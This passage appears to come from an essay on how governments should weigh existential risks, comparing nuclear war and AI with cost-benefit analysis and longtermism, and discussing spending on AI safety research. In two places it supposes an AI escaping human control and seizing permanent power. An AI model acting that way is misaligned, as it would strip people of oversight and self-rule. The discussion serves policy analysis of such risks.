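Nuclear war matters more for how AI ranks among government priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%. He puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%, and the chance that AI does at 10%. A government that cares only about existential catastrophes would therefore rate AI as 100 times as great a danger. If it Instead counts expected deaths, and assumes that a nuclear war would kill five people in nine and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, AI is less than four times as great a danger (an expected 10% of people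 killed, against 2.8%). With a fixed budget, strong longtermists would move money from nuclear programs to AI and pandemics, though they might not move all of it, because a nuclear war could leave survivors less able to cope with other threats.

Another difference concerns futures in which everyone survives but lives under permanently bad conditions. An AI, or a small group that controls one, might take power permanently without killing anyone. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure that loss. An analyst could add what people alive today would pay to avoid oppression, but if the regime lasted a million years, nearly all of its victims would be people who don't exist yet.

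Reasons based on human survival don't always cover such futures either. If all that matters is that humans continue to exist, an eternal dictatorship preserves what matters. Johnston, in Boston Review, argued that Scheffler's reasoning should lead to a stronger claim, because some futures with surviving humans would give little point to our efforts now. His examples were a future in which humans are nothing but docile food for aliens and one in which crime families fight over the galaxy. On Johnston's version, people who care about having successors have a reason to prevent permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

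Much safety research would help against both dangers, because an AI has to escape human control before it can either kill people or rule them. The aims could conflict over who should control AI. A single government with a monopoly on powerful AI might be very good at preventing anyone from building a lethal system, but it might also be impossible to remove. Someone who counts only deaths would approve of this more readily than someone who also worries about permanent tyranny.

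### How much risk would cost-benefit policy leave?

Shulman and Thornley think governments could reduce existential risk almost as much by following cost-benefit analysis as by following strong longtermism. The most promising measures, including AI safety research, already pass a cost-benefit test. A strong longtermist government would also fund measures that fail this test, but they would be less effective.

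Putting one measure in place also reduces the benefit of adding another. In one of their examples, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the second would remove only another quarter of a point.

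We can roughly check their claim for AI with the research formula from the donor's comparison, in which each doubling of research removes 5% of the remaining risk. If $1 billion has already been spent and the risk of extinction is 1%, then on the cautious figures the United States should keep spending until the total reaches about $545 billion.

| Total spending | Remaining risk | Reduction from 1% |
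|---|---|---|
| $545 billion (the cost-benefit limit) | 0.63% | 0.37 points |
| $5.45 trillion | 0.53% | 0.47 points |
| $54.5 trillion | 0.45% | 0.55 points |

Spending up to the cost-benefit limit achieves about four-fifths of what ten times as much money would, and two-thirds of what a hundred times as much would. "Most" is therefore a fair description, but "almost as much" is too strong. The formula is only a guess, though. If some of the risk would remain no matter how much research was done, the extra trillions would buy even less, and Shulman and Thornley would be closer to right.

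A strong longtermist might still not be satisfied. Going from $545 billion to $5.45 trillion removes another tenth of a percentage point of risk, which would save nearly 100 billion lives in expectation if 100 trillion future people are at stake. Someone who believes those numbers has to accept the limit because voters won't support more or because governments shouldn't impose such costs, not because the remaining risk is too small to matter.

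Ord doubted that the limit would be high enough even to fund the package. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he put its official value of a life at about a fifth of the American figure. If Britain paid for the same package alone, the benefits would therefore be about 25 times smaller than in the American calculation. Thornley replied that the American calculation used very cautious assumptions, and that countries could share the cost. He cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American analysts had found it worthwhile even if the United States acted alone, and more so if others joined. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. The more the argument relies on them, the less convincing the claim that cost-benefit analysis will be enough.

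### Paying for a moral aim

Cost-benefit analysis can include some concern for the future if citizens are willing to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley use the term "altruistic willingness to pay" for what people would pay for a moral aim that doesn't benefit them directly. They take the idea from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Eric Posner, who argue that people lose something when a policy goes against their moral commitments, and that analysts should measure the loss by what those people would pay to prevent it.

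American officials have occasionally done this. When the Department of Justice required public buildings to be easier to enter, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs valued the change at pennies each. The department also considered what Americans would pay to prevent rape when it wrote rules for prisons. In 1989 a court rejected the Department of the Interior's method of measuring environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

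If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend

$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to build extensive refuges. Over a decade it comes to $16.5 billion, or $1.65 million for each place in a refuge for 10,000 people. They suggest spending it on projects that do little for people alive today, but the same reasoning could apply to AI safety once ordinary benefits no longer justify spending more. For comparison, their package includes up to $1 billion a year for AI.

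One objection is that altruism leads to double counting. If I value a benefit to you, I should presumably also mind the cost to you, and the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people won't pay for the refuges built today, so no cost to them offsets the benefit. Another objection is that donors should pay for moral causes themselves. But many people will contribute only if they know others are contributing too, and a tax can guarantee that.

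The $5 is only an example, and the real amount would be hard to measure. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American thought that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction. At that rate, each American's share would be over $9,000 a year, almost 2,000 times as much as $5. The same people thought the world already spent 2%, a large overestimate, so they may not have had a clear idea of the sums involved. They were also thinking of their own safety, not just the future. To find out what citizens would really pay, an official would have to tell them how much it would cost their household and what they would have to give up.

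Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept this limit in politics, both publicly and privately, even after governments have funded everything it allows. They think longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and they fear that people will shut longtermists out of politics if they suspect them of wanting to burden the present generation for the sake of the future. Longtermists can still argue for their view, and if they persuade people to care more about the future, the limit rises.

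Ord worried that cost-benefit analysis persuades civil servants but bores or repels voters and politicians. Thornley replied that he was proposing a standard for which policies to support, not a way to defend them in public. A campaigner could talk about grandchildren or the unbroken chain of generations, as long as the policy would also pass a cost-benefit test. That settles most of their practical disagreement over AI safety research, because the first $10 billion could pass the test without any altruistic spending. They would disagree more if governments had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars and a substantial risk remained.
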